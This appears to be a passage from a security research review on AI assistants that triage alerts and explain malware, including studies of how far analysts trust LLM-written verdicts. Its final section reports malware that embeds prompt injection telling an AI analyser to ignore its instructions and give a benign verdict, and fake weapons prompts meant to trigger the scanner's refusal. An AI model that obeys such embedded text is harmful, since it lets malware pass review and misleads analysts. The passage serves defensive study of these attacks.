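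Some studies use simulated analysts instead of real ones. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant for intrusion alerts this way and found large improvements, but in about 15 cases the simulated analyst changed a correct decision to a wrong one after taking the assistant's advice. The designers of a simulation choose the rule for accepting advice, so such studies cannot show how easily real analysts are misled.

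### Reports written by language models

According to *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), detectors based on conventional machine learning usually output a label or feature-level explanations. Neither shows an analyst what a program does. Newer tools use large language models to write a description. Microsoft's agent produces a paragraph on the sender, the links and the likely intent, and the *Malaika* system generates a report on an Android app from its decompiled code and text strings.

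Such reports are easier to read than a map, but Qian and colleagues warn that language models turn partial evidence into overconfident claims about a program's behaviour. Their system therefore has one agent propose what the code does and another check whether the evidence supports that claim.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied how analysts use such reports. They built an assistant for a university SOC that looks up an alert in the same systems an analyst would consult and drafts a closing report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets, reusing at least part of its text on 91% of them but keeping its verdict on only 67%.

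Nearly all their corrections, however, were towards benign. Of the 40 tickets that the assistant labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. In all seven outright conflicts, the assistant had labelled the ticket malicious and the analyst judged it benign. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Most alerts are harmless, and nobody checked the verdicts independently, so those 38 may all have been correct. The study reports no case of an analyst catching a false benign verdict.

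During the first four weeks, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets because it described its search results only in words. Use rose after Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original pages, and analysts attached at least some of these to 90% of later reports. Another part of the system takes the screenshots from a reputation service, so the language model cannot invent them. An attribution map has no such outside source, so an analyst can check it only by running another interpreter on the same classifier.

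### Malware that addresses AI tools

Attackers have begun to target the language models in these products. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a malware sample that tried to get a benign verdict through prompt injection, using text that told any AI model reading it to disregard its instructions. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case of its kind and reports that it failed. The sample looked like an experiment or an isolated component.

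By 2026, such text was turning up in active campaigns. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that SentinelLabs found it in a backdoor linked to North Korea. Other attackers try to make the model refuse to continue. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) describes code containing fake requests about weapons, so that a scanner's safety rules stop the analysis before it reaches the harmful part. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports the same technique in a malicious script, and *GuardBreaker* (WeLiveSecurity), from the security company ESET, explains how a single code comment could have this effect. In October 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an overview from Cisco's Talos group, grouped these techniques under the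 name "AI-analysis evasion".

These cases confirm that malware authors now write text aimed at the tools that analyse their files, but none of the cases involves a forged attribution map. The injected text works only on a model that reads it and may treat it as an instruction. Its only effect on a SHAP display might be to change a few features.

The two kinds of text also have different effects. Text that makes the model refuse leaves the analyst with no explanation, which a product can treat as a warning sign. Text that gets a benign verdict is closer to a joint attack, because the same model writes the verdict and the explanation, and a model that gives a benign verdict will probably also give reasons for it. Both kinds of text stay in the file, where a person or a simple search can find them.

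No documented field case appears to involve a file built to forge an attribution map. Attackers may have little reason to build one while a benign label is enough to avoid review and few analysts open the maps. Investigators would also struggle to recognise such a file without the classifier and interpreter it targeted, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.
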